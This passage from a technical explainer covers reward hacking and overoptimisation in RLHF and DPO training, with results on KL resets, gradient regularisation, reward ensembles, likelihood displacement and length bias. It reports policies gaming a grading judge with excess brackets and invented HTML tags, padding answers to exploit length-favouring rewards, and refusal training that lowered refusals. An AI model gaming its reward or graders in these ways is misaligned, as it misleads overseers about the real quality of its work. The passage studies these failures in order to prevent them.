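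If each round reached its optimum, it would multiply a response's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. After $i$ rounds the total multiplier would be $\exp(ir/\beta)$, the same as after one round with a penalty of $\beta/i$. Resets should then be no better than a weaker penalty. In experiments on summarising Reddit posts, however, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with resets scored higher on an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model than models trained with any fixed $\beta$ tested.

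In the team's explanation, the proxy reward rises quickly at the start of each round, when the gradient, which measures how strongly the reward responds to small changes in the weights, is large. After the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the training reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's current responses. A reset at that point starts the next round where the scores are more trustworthy. It was therefore important to keep training after the reward stopped rising, which makes the method slow.

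Compared with GRPO with a fixed KL penalty, resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62% to 78% for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 69% to 76% for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. They raised it from 54% to 70% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model but left it at about 82% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding resets to DPO made little difference.

The benefit did not carry over reliably to general instructions. On the AlpacaFarm dataset, resets were slightly better than a fixed KL penalty for the smallest of three Qwen models, slightly worse for the middle one, and 3.6 points worse for the largest, which has 3 billion parameters. Resets also remove the fixed limit on total drift. If the model has a bad habit that the reward model favours at the end of a round, the reset makes that habit part of the new reference model, and the KL penalty no longer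 discourages it.

### Steering towards flat regions

*Gradient regularisation* aims for the same effect directly, by subtracting a penalty on the squared size of the gradient:

$$\max_\theta\; \hat J(\theta) - \gamma\,\big\|\nabla \hat J(\theta)\big\|^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $\gamma$ for the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the proxy reward. The rationale is that true quality usually changes little between similar responses. If adding a few brackets to an answer raises its score sharply, the score is probably wrong, and a policy that depends on the brackets is at a sharp maximum.

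The formal version of this argument makes assumptions that text does not satisfy. It treats responses as points in a continuous space, normally distributed around an average response, and assumes that true quality changes smoothly with distance. But in mathematics, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Even in theory, the method does not protect against a broad, flat region of mistaken scores. For example, if a reward model gives every long answer the same undeserved bonus, there is no narrow peak for the method to avoid.

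To apply the penalty, the training program computes the gradient and moves the weights slightly along it. It then computes the gradient again on the same responses and uses the difference between the two gradients. In one set of mathematics training runs, this lengthened each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so each full training step took only about 1% longer.

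The researchers tested the method on three kinds of reward. For AlpacaFarm they trained reward models on preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano, which also judged the final responses. For the school mathematics problems of GSM8K they used either a rule that checked the answer and its format, or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that graded the answer with the correct solution in view. The table gives win rates for AlpacaFarm and true accuracy for GSM8K, in per cent:

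| Task and reward | Size of Qwen2.5 policy | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, rule | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, rule | 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, judge | 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, judge | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The clearest case of hacking involved the judge. Training without regularisation reduced the share of problems the larger policy solved from 37.5% to 1.9%. Unregularised policies learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient grew as the hacking began, so its size might serve as a warning, although a policy could also settle where the reward is flat but wrong, which would not trigger the warning.

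Even with the rule-based reward, unregularised policies over-optimised for the easy formatting points. On the harder MATH benchmark, accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% without regularisation, then fell to 14.3%. With gradient regularisation, it reached 16.2%. Average reward can hide this kind of loss because gains on easy questions offset it.

For AlpacaFarm, the same model supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the test could not reveal flaws in that model's preferences. Accuracy on GSM8K does not have this problem. The largest policy tested had 3 billion parameters, and it is still unknown how the method behaves in long training runs on much larger models.

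### Scoring with several reward models

Disagreement between reward models may help to locate reward errors. An *ensemble* scores each response with several models, and pessimistic scoring lowers the reward where they disagree, for example by taking the lowest score. Suppose three models score response A at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and response B at 0.5, 1.0 and 6.0. B has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0, but A has the higher minimum, 1.9 against 0.5. Training on the minimum therefore does not reward the policy for exploiting the third model's high score for B.

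Pessimistic scoring relies on the models making different mistakes. If all three overrate flattery because their raters liked it, the minimum is as wrong as any single score. Ensembles therefore reduce hacking but don't eliminate it, and optimisation gradually shifts towards the errors the members share.

Pessimism can also make a policy too cautious, because reward models may disagree about an unusual response that is excellent. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) leaves the reward unchanged and uses disagreement to apply a KL penalty only to doubtful samples. A sample's doubt score is the share of other samples in the batch that it beats on the proxy reward, minus the average share that it beats on two auxiliary reward models. A sample that beats 95% of the others on the proxy but an average of 30% on the auxiliary models has a doubt score of 0.65.

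He and colleagues report that penalising only the samples with the most uncertain rewards, about 10% of each batch, was enough to prevent reward hacking and left the policy free to improve on the rest. They also reset the reference model periodically and gave extra weight to good samples that differed from the others. In one of their image-generation examples, the proxy measured whether a picture contained legible text, and ordinary training produced readable signs in noisy, unrealistic scenes. For images, small quality models could check the proxy's scores with little compute. For language models, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *IR³* that ensembles can take a lot of compute.

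Robust optimisation is a more systematic form of pessimism that plans for the worst case within a set of possible true rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) combines it with the correlated-proxy framework, in which the correlation between the proxy and the true reward limits how far the two can differ on familiar responses.

### Limiting one component of the reward

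A reward often has several components, such as helpfulness, style and length, and each may be a useful guide to response quality only up to a point. A developer can stop rewarding a component past that point instead of limiting the policy's total drift. In the earlier example of answer length, the fitted score is 25 at the best length of 400 words. Capping the score at 25 would remove the incentive to write answers longer than that, while leaving the policy free to change in every other respect.

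To set such a cap, a developer has to know where the component stops being informative, which requires measuring true quality beyond the original training data. The right cap may also depend on the other components. A detailed technical answer can justify a length that would be padding in a greeting, so one cap for all prompts will be wrong for many of them.

Beigi and colleagues developed a related method that limits the part of a reward associated with known hacks. They compare a trained policy's responses with those of the model it started from, and fit a reward function that explains the difference. They split that function's score into contributions from many features. They identify the features that contribute far more than usual in a small set of known hacked responses, and group these into a "hacking" component $\hat r_{\mathrm{hack}}$. Further training maximises the remaining reward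 while keeping the average of this component below a limit $\epsilon$, typically 10–20% of its original value.

The penalty on the hacking component adjusts itself:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat r_{\mathrm{hack}}] - \epsilon\big)\Big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $\alpha$ scales each adjustment. With a component average of 0.6, a limit of 0.1 and an $\alpha$ of 0.5, an update adds $0.5 \times (0.6 - 0.1) = 0.25$ to $\lambda$. The penalty keeps growing until the average falls to the limit, and weakens if the average drops below it.

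The team tested this method and three related ones on overoptimised rewards, excessive length and needless refusals. It reports consistently less hacking, with capabilities within 3% of the original model's. The reconstructed rewards correlated with the real ones at 0.89 or higher, and the selected features identified hacked responses with more than 90% precision. These figures depend on having examples of the hack in advance, so the method is better for repairing known faults than for preventing unknown ones. The limit also applies to the average hacking score, so a policy could satisfy it while severely misleading one user in a hundred. For example, if 1% of responses score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.1, which is within the limit.

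## How likelihood terms keep good answers probable

KL penalties and reward caps limit how far training can pursue the proxy. A likelihood term adds the log-likelihood of particular text to the objective, so training loses something when that text becomes less probable. InstructGPT had an early one, which OpenAI added to the objective $J(\pi)$ to repair the losses that PPO had caused on public benchmarks. Lambert gives the extra term as

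$$J(\pi) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}$ is pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The KL penalty averages over the policy's own responses to the training prompts. If few of those prompts ask for a translation, the policy could lose much of its French at almost no cost in KL divergence. The pretraining term covers abilities like this because it averages over a much wider range of text.

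DPO needs a likelihood term for a different reason. Its loss can fall while the chosen answers themselves become less probable.

### From the KL-penalised optimum to DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by a normaliser $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

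$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Every reward function thus corresponds to an optimal policy, and the policy determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Write $\delta^+$ and $\delta^-$ for the log-ratios $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of the chosen and rejected responses. Substituting into the reward model's loss gives

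$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\delta^+ - \delta^-)\big)\big]$$

In DPO, the policy also serves as the reward model, so a developer can train it on a fixed set of preference pairs without sampling responses. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at summarisation and single-turn dialogue in tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

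For each pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta(\delta^- - \delta^+)\big)\,\Big[\nabla\log\pi(y^+\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\Big]$$

Each update pushes the likelihood of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with equal weight on the two. Across pairs, those ranked wrongly get the most weight, as in reward-model training. In experiments without this weighting across pairs, the model could degenerate.

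### How the loss can fall as the chosen response becomes less likely

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training lowers the chosen response's log-ratio by 2 and the rejected one's by 10. The difference is now 8, and the loss drops to −log σ(0.8), or 0.371, even though the chosen response is only about one-seventh as probable as before. The loss would be the same if the chosen log-ratio had risen by 2 and the rejected one had fallen by 6.

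Since probabilities sum to one, any probability the two compared responses lose must go to others. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.45 each and C, a bad response, 0.10. The data contain one comparison, in which a rater preferred A to B. The DPO loss is lowest when B has zero probability, however the policy divides the rest between A and C. A policy that writes C half the time and A the other half therefore has the same loss as one that always writes A.

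*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that the DPO loss can have many minimisers. Given one minimising policy, we can multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a prompt by the same factor, distribute the remaining probability in any way over other responses, and still have a minimiser. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does not allow this shift, because it samples from the policy and penalises drift from the reference model wherever it occurs. DPO takes β from the same objective but evaluates the policy only on the recorded pairs.

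### Experiments with a single token

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the chosen responses' average log-likelihood during successful preference training *likelihood displacement*. Earlier explanations had blamed limited model capacity, long responses or interference between many training examples. To rule these out, the team trained on one prompt at a time, with responses of a single token. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, the team ran DPO and recorded the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten prompts:

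| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability mostly went to other spellings of the chosen token, but when they had similar meanings, much of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to output "Yes".

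### Why similar responses cause displacement

To compute the probability of the next token, a language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$. Each token $z$ has its own list, $W_z$, and its probability is proportional to $\exp(W_z\cdot h)$. The difference in log-likelihood between a chosen and a rejected token is therefore $(W_{y^+}-W_{y^-})\cdot h$, and training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$. Anything the two tokens' lists have in common cancels out of this direction.

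For instance, let the first of two coordinates measure how negative a token is and the second how mild. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, −1) and "Yes" is (−2, 1), so training moves $h$ along (−1, 2). A step of half that length leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 2.5 and raises that of "Yes" by 2. If the three tokens started with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they end with about 0.53, 0.003 and 0.46. The preference for "No" over "Never" has become much stronger, as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained most of the probability that "No" lost. (Real training also changes the tokens' own vectors, which this example holds fixed.)

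For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity or CHES score. Let $S^+$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $S^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = S^+\cdot S^- - \|S^+\|^2$$

If $S^+$ is (3, 1), a rejected response with $S^-$ = (4, 1) gives a score of 3, and one with $S^-$ = (1, 3) gives −4. The analysis predicts more displacement for the pair that scores 3. The formula simplifies an exact expression by setting its many coefficients to 1. The team justified this simplification by checking that the coefficients were mostly positive in real models.

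Experiments supported the prediction. The team ranked the pairs in a public preference dataset by CHES score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Training on subsets with higher scores lowered the log-likelihood of the chosen responses more, and training on subsets with low scores raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

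Kim and colleagues found a related effect across prompts. One gradient step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response, lowered that of the rejected one, and also raised that of a response similar in meaning to the chosen one. After one step on a whole batch of pairs, many chosen responses became less probable. An update meant for one response evidently also changes the probability of others with related meanings, so a loss that treats each pair separately cannot control what happens to all of them.

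### Training towards refusals that reduced them

Displacement caused harm in a safety experiment by Razin and colleagues. They used two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model being trained, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred, and a reward model chose between responses of the same type. Training aimed only to make the models refuse, so any drop in refusals could not be explained as a trade-off for greater helpfulness.

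On the training prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so the experiment resembled training a model to prefer "No" over "Never". Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of the other, and compliant answers became more likely.

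The paper's proposed remedy is to keep only the 5% of preference pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. The correction is needed because longer rejected responses otherwise tend to score higher. DPO on this subset raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to the loss on the full dataset also prevented the drop in refusals, but raised refusal rates less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, while keeping more brought the drop back. A developer who already has refusal labels could probably get much of the benefit by discarding pairs in which both responses are refusals or both are not, since these had the highest scores. The score should be more useful where no such labels exist.

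### When displacement is harmless

Displacement does no harm if the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, as when it moves from "Yes" to "yes". Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record. *AIPO* (2024), for example, reports that a variant of DPO improved performance even as the log-likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses both fell. The paper still added a likelihood term, on the grounds that rapid changes in the output distribution may be unstable.

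Some decline is also to be expected. Developers often run SFT on the chosen responses before DPO, so these responses resemble samples from the reference model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that in this case

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta^+\big] \approx -\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

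The right-hand side is zero at the start and negative after any change to the policy. A model that learns to write better responses than the chosen ones has to make the chosen ones less probable. In the summarisation experiments, quality first rose and then fell as the chosen responses became less likely. A drop in their log-likelihood is therefore weak evidence of damage until someone checks samples from the policy.

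### Adding the log-likelihood of the chosen response

The simplest remedy is to run SFT on the chosen responses at the same time as DPO. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y^+|}\,\log\pi(y^+\mid x)$$

where $|y^+|$ is the length of the chosen response in tokens and α sets the weight of the new term. They sampled 30 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K from Llama-2-70B-chat and paired solutions that reached the correct answer with ones that did not. After one round of training on these pairs, they trained the resulting model on fresh pairs of its own, and so on for four rounds.

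| Training | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 55.6 |
| SFT on the dataset's own solutions | 63.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 |
| DPO | 61.8 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, one round | 73.1 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, four rounds | 81.6 |

With SFT alone, the rejected solutions became more probable almost as fast as the chosen ones, since both are worked solutions to the same problems. With DPO alone, the chosen solutions became less probable. Only the combined loss made the chosen solutions more probable and the rejected ones less probable. Running SFT before DPO could not replace the combined loss, because DPO undid the effect of SFT. Later rounds also helped more than extra data. A second round gave 78.0%, compared with 74.8% from doubling the pairs in a single round.

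In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) object that the likelihood term's weight, α, is hard to set. If α is too small, displacement continues. If it is too large, training becomes SFT and the policy drifts from the reference model. They calculate that with the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the likelihood term pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as strongly as DPO does.

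Their calculation leaves out the division by length in the loss of Pang and colleagues, which greatly reduces the likelihood term's weight. For a 200-token solution, that weight is 1/200, or 0.005, compared with 0.05 for DPO at the start of training. DPO's weight shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair, and falls to 0.005 when the implied reward difference reaches about 2.9. The likelihood term therefore has little influence at first, but becomes the main influence for pairs that the policy already ranks confidently, where little is left to learn from the contrast.

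The method is still in use. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (October 2026) uses the same length-normalised loss to train a model on preferences derived from the model's own judgements, and reports that this loss outperforms plain DPO in that setting. Lambert is less impressed by such regularisers in general, and describes most of them as scaffolding that developers add to stabilise one setup and drop in the next generation of models.

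### Why an SFT term can protect against reward errors

Liu and colleagues provide a theoretical reason for the same combination. They look for the policy that does best when the reward function is as unfavourable to it as the preference labels allow:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}(r) + \eta\Big( \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\Big\}$$

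The first term keeps the reward function close to the labels. The rest, with weight η, is the policy's advantage over a baseline policy $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$, minus the usual penalty. If the labels provide little information about a response, the minimisation can assign it a low reward while barely worsening the fit to the labels, so a policy cannot gain by favouring that response.

This problem looks much harder than DPO, but it reduces to something simple. Under certain conditions, the maximum and minimum can change places. The inner problem is then the ordinary KL-penalised objective, whose highest value is $\beta\log Z(x)$. What remains is to minimise

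$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}(r) + \eta\Big(\beta\log Z(x) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r]\Big)$$

averaged over prompts. Replacing $r$ by $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$, as in the derivation of DPO, cancels the normaliser again and leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

plus a constant. The second term is an SFT loss on the baseline's responses. If the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses, the result is DPO with a likelihood term. The new term changes the direction of each update, whereas β by itself only rescales the update that a pair produces.

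The trained policy's shortfall against any policy that the data cover well shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of preference pairs. Like the guarantee for chi-squared preference optimisation, this one does not protect against raters' biases. Exchanging the maximum and minimum also requires the set of reward functions to be suitably convex, which holds for linear models but may not hold for neural networks.

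The combined loss provides this protection by treating every response outside the data as bad. In the example with A, B and C, it leads to a policy that always writes A. That is right if C is bad, as the example assumes, but the policy would also never write C if C were excellent.

In experiments with two 7-billion-parameter models, the likelihood term clearly kept the chosen responses more probable than DPO did. Its effect on answer quality was smaller. In 150 comparisons for each model, GPT-4 preferred the answers of the version trained with the term to those of the DPO version 56% and 54% of the time, with a standard error of about 4 points. Scores on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions whose answers a model grades from 1 to 10, rose from 7.28 to 7.38 and from 7.69 to 7.92. All the differences favour the likelihood term, so a real but modest benefit is plausible.

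### Changing the preference loss itself

Other methods alter the comparison inside the DPO loss. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty when the chosen response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\delta^+ - \delta^- - \lambda\max(0,\,-\delta^+)\big]\Big)$$

In the earlier example, where the chosen log-ratio falls by 2 and the rejected one by 10, a penalty strength λ of 5 raises the loss from 0.371 to 0.798, above its starting value. But Cho and colleagues point out that a large enough fall in the rejected log-ratio can still offset the penalty. If that log-ratio falls by 20 instead of 10, the loss returns to 0.371.

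They propose Bounded-DPO, which limits the benefit of suppressing the rejected response. The loss replaces the policy's probability for that response with a mixture, giving weight μ to the policy and 1 − μ to the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\delta^+ - \log\big(\mu\, e^{\delta^-} + 1 - \mu\big)\big]\Big)$$

With μ = 0.5, a rejected response adds at most log 2, or 0.69, to the difference, even if its probability falls to zero. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a dataset with a single pair, the chosen response keeps at least 1 − μ times its reference probability as long as every step lowers the loss. The proof does not extend to a real dataset, where average loss can fall while individual chosen responses lose probability. They report that the method outperforms DPO, DPO-Positive and DPO with a likelihood term.

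Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, make a smaller change and multiply the rejected log-ratio by a factor $f$ slightly below 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\delta^+ - f\,\delta^-]\big)$$

This weakens the downward push on the probability of the rejected response, and so reduces how much the probability of a similar chosen response falls with it. The table compares all these losses, with β = 0.1, on two outcomes that have the same DPO loss. Every loss starts at 0.693, and the likelihood term includes only the change since the start.

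| Loss | Chosen −2, rejected −10 | Chosen +2, rejected −6 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.371 | 0.371 |
| With likelihood term (α = 1, 200 tokens) | 0.381 | 0.361 |
| DPO-Positive (λ = 5) | 0.798 | 0.371 |
| Bounded-DPO (μ = 0.5) | 0.761 | 0.568 |
| DPO-Shift ($f$ = 0.9) | 0.403 | 0.390 |

DPO-Positive and Bounded-DPO make this displacement worse than it would be without training. The likelihood term and DPO-Shift barely change the loss, so any benefit must come from small gradient differences that accumulate over many updates.

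Yang and colleagues show that DPO-Shift raises the likelihood of the chosen response but lowers ranking accuracy. The size of the likelihood gain from a lower $f$ depends on whether the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-likelihoods point in similar directions, as they did for 71% of test pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. A lower $f$ also usually shrinks the margin between the two responses. With $f$ raised to 1.05, a Llama 3 model of 8 billion parameters soon produced unreadable text.

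With $f$ = 0.95, the model's perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so these figures correspond to 1.5 and 2.9 nats per token. Yet at this setting, neither of the two models tested scored higher on MT-Bench than its DPO version. Of the 16 settings of $f$ tested, seven beat DPO for Llama 3 and three did for Qwen 2. The best Llama score was 6.74, against 6.51 for DPO, but the best of 16 attempts would probably beat a single DPO run even if the method had no effect. The method clearly keeps chosen answers probable, but the evidence that this improves new answers is weak.

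*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (June 2026) describes another variant, which adds a third response to each pair. The reference model generates this response by always taking its most probable next token. A penalty based on this response applies only while the policy assigns the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. This condition compares total log-likelihoods, which fall with every extra token, so the penalty may stay active for a long chosen response even after the policy has learned the preference. The paper abbreviates its method to DPOP, which is also the usual abbreviation for DPO-Positive.

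### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether DPO can overoptimise even though it has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, two related methods that apply different functions to the same difference in implied reward, $z = \beta(\delta^+-\delta^-)$. IPO minimises $(z-1)^2$, which moves the difference towards 1, and SLiC minimises $\max(0, 1-z)$, which stops pushing the difference up once it reaches 1. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

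For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. Runs with a weak constraint peaked after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. At the same β, IPO stayed closer to the reference model and overoptimised less than the other two methods. The largest models were less prone to this decline than the smallest, whose win rates began to fall almost at once.

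The win rates followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, $d\,(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. This curve had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence itself. A quadratic in $d$, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well, so the data support a win rate that rises and then falls as $d$ increases but don't determine the exact formula.

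The cause may differ from that in reinforcement learning, where training moves the policy towards responses that a fixed reward model overrates. In DPO the policy and the implied reward are the same network, and a finite set of pairs does not fully determine either. Suppose one rater prefers response A to response B, another prefers B to A, and no one has rated response C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, every policy that also does so minimises the DPO loss, including one that produces C 98% of the time. In a small artificial task with a single preference between two sequences, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, even when the model had first undergone SFT on the preferred sequence.

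The usual training statistics did not reveal the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the implied reward's accuracy in ranking preference pairs was almost unrelated to the win rate. For IPO, the two were weakly related, but the relation disappeared when the team compared models of the same size. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the best ranking accuracy could therefore easily pick one from after the win rate had peaked.

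Because DPO is known to lengthen answers, the team also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length correction. This model had higher win rates when the comparison allowed for length, but did worse than standard DPO at low divergence. Its win rate still rose and then fell as the divergence grew, and the correction may even have worsened the overoptimisation.

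## How response length is exploited and controlled

PPO and DPO both tend to make a model's answers longer, even when the extra text adds nothing. This happens partly because labels favour longer answers, partly because reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and partly because loss functions weight long and short responses differently. Fixing one cause may leave the others in place. For example, a loss function can still encourage long wrong answers even when the labels are perfectly balanced.

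### Labels that favour the longer answer

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the preferred response in a pair is the longer one. Always picking the longer response matched 55.7% of the human labels in WebGPT's question-answering data, 59.6% of labels derived from upvotes on technical Stack Exchange answers, and 63.1% of labels in RLCD, a set of conversations in which a model was instructed to write both good and bad responses. Some of this preference may be justified, since a fuller answer often contains more of what the reader needs.

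Length differences can be much larger when models produce the pairs, as the Allen Institute found when it built preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version of Olmo 3 that answers without a long chain of reasoning. In about a fifth of the pairs a GPT model judged, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. The corresponding figure was 564 tokens for pairs in which a large model's response was automatically chosen over a small model's. These labels favoured length too, because larger models write more.

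### How reward models amplify the preference

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on the three datasets, then used PPO with a KL penalty to optimise 7-billion-parameter Llama policies against them. A slight preference for length in the labels became a strong one in the rewards:

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
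| Correlation between reward and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, PPO with learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, PPO with length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The team estimated the share of the reward gain that was not due to length by sorting responses into 20-token bins and comparing rewards before and after PPO within each bin. The 2% estimate for WebGPT is uncertain because few bins contained responses from both before and after training. With a KL penalty three times as strong, responses stayed shorter and the share was 15%. On Stack Exchange, responses were already close to the length limit, so PPO had less room to gain reward by lengthening them.

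The length-only reward ignored content altogether. For a target length $L$, it was

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, the length-only reward gives a 78-token response a score of 0.5 and a 156-token response a score of 1. Policies trained on this reward did about as well as those trained on a learned reward. Language models judged the comparisons, and their bias towards longer responses could explain some of that result. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight SFT responses gave win rates of only 48% and 52%, although these responses were longer than the trained policy's. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive. Without the penalty, the win rates for the length-only reward fell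 to 53% and 51%.

The team also tracked how confidently the reward models ranked each training pair. For most pairs, the difference between the two responses' scores stayed near zero. When the models were confident, they usually ranked the longer response first, whether or not that ranking was correct. A small set of easy pairs may therefore have taught the models to rely on length.

A correlation between length and reward does not show whether the reward model responds to length or to the content that comes with it. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, tried to separate the two by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite responses to a different length while keeping their meaning, for instance by adding or removing filler. They counted a flip if a reward model scored a long response A above a shorter B, but scored B above a shortened A. For 47% of about 50,000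 pairs, more than half of these tests produced a flip. The share is probably lower among ordinary pairs, because they had selected pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer.

Reward need not rise linearly with length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve to the scores of a reward model trained on Anthropic's preference data. The score rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. Few responses in this dataset exceed 300 tokens, so the curve may flatten at a different length for other data.

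### Why long pairs dominate DPO

DPO compares the log-ratios $\delta^+$ and $\delta^-$ of the chosen and rejected responses, and each log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Suppose training raises the log-likelihood of every token in the chosen response by 0.02 and lowers that of every token in the rejected response by the same amount. If both responses have 50 tokens, $\delta^+ - \delta^-$ is 2 nats, and the implied reward difference at β = 0.1 is 0.2. If both have 500 tokens, $\delta^+ - \delta^-$ is 20 nats, and the implied reward difference is 2.

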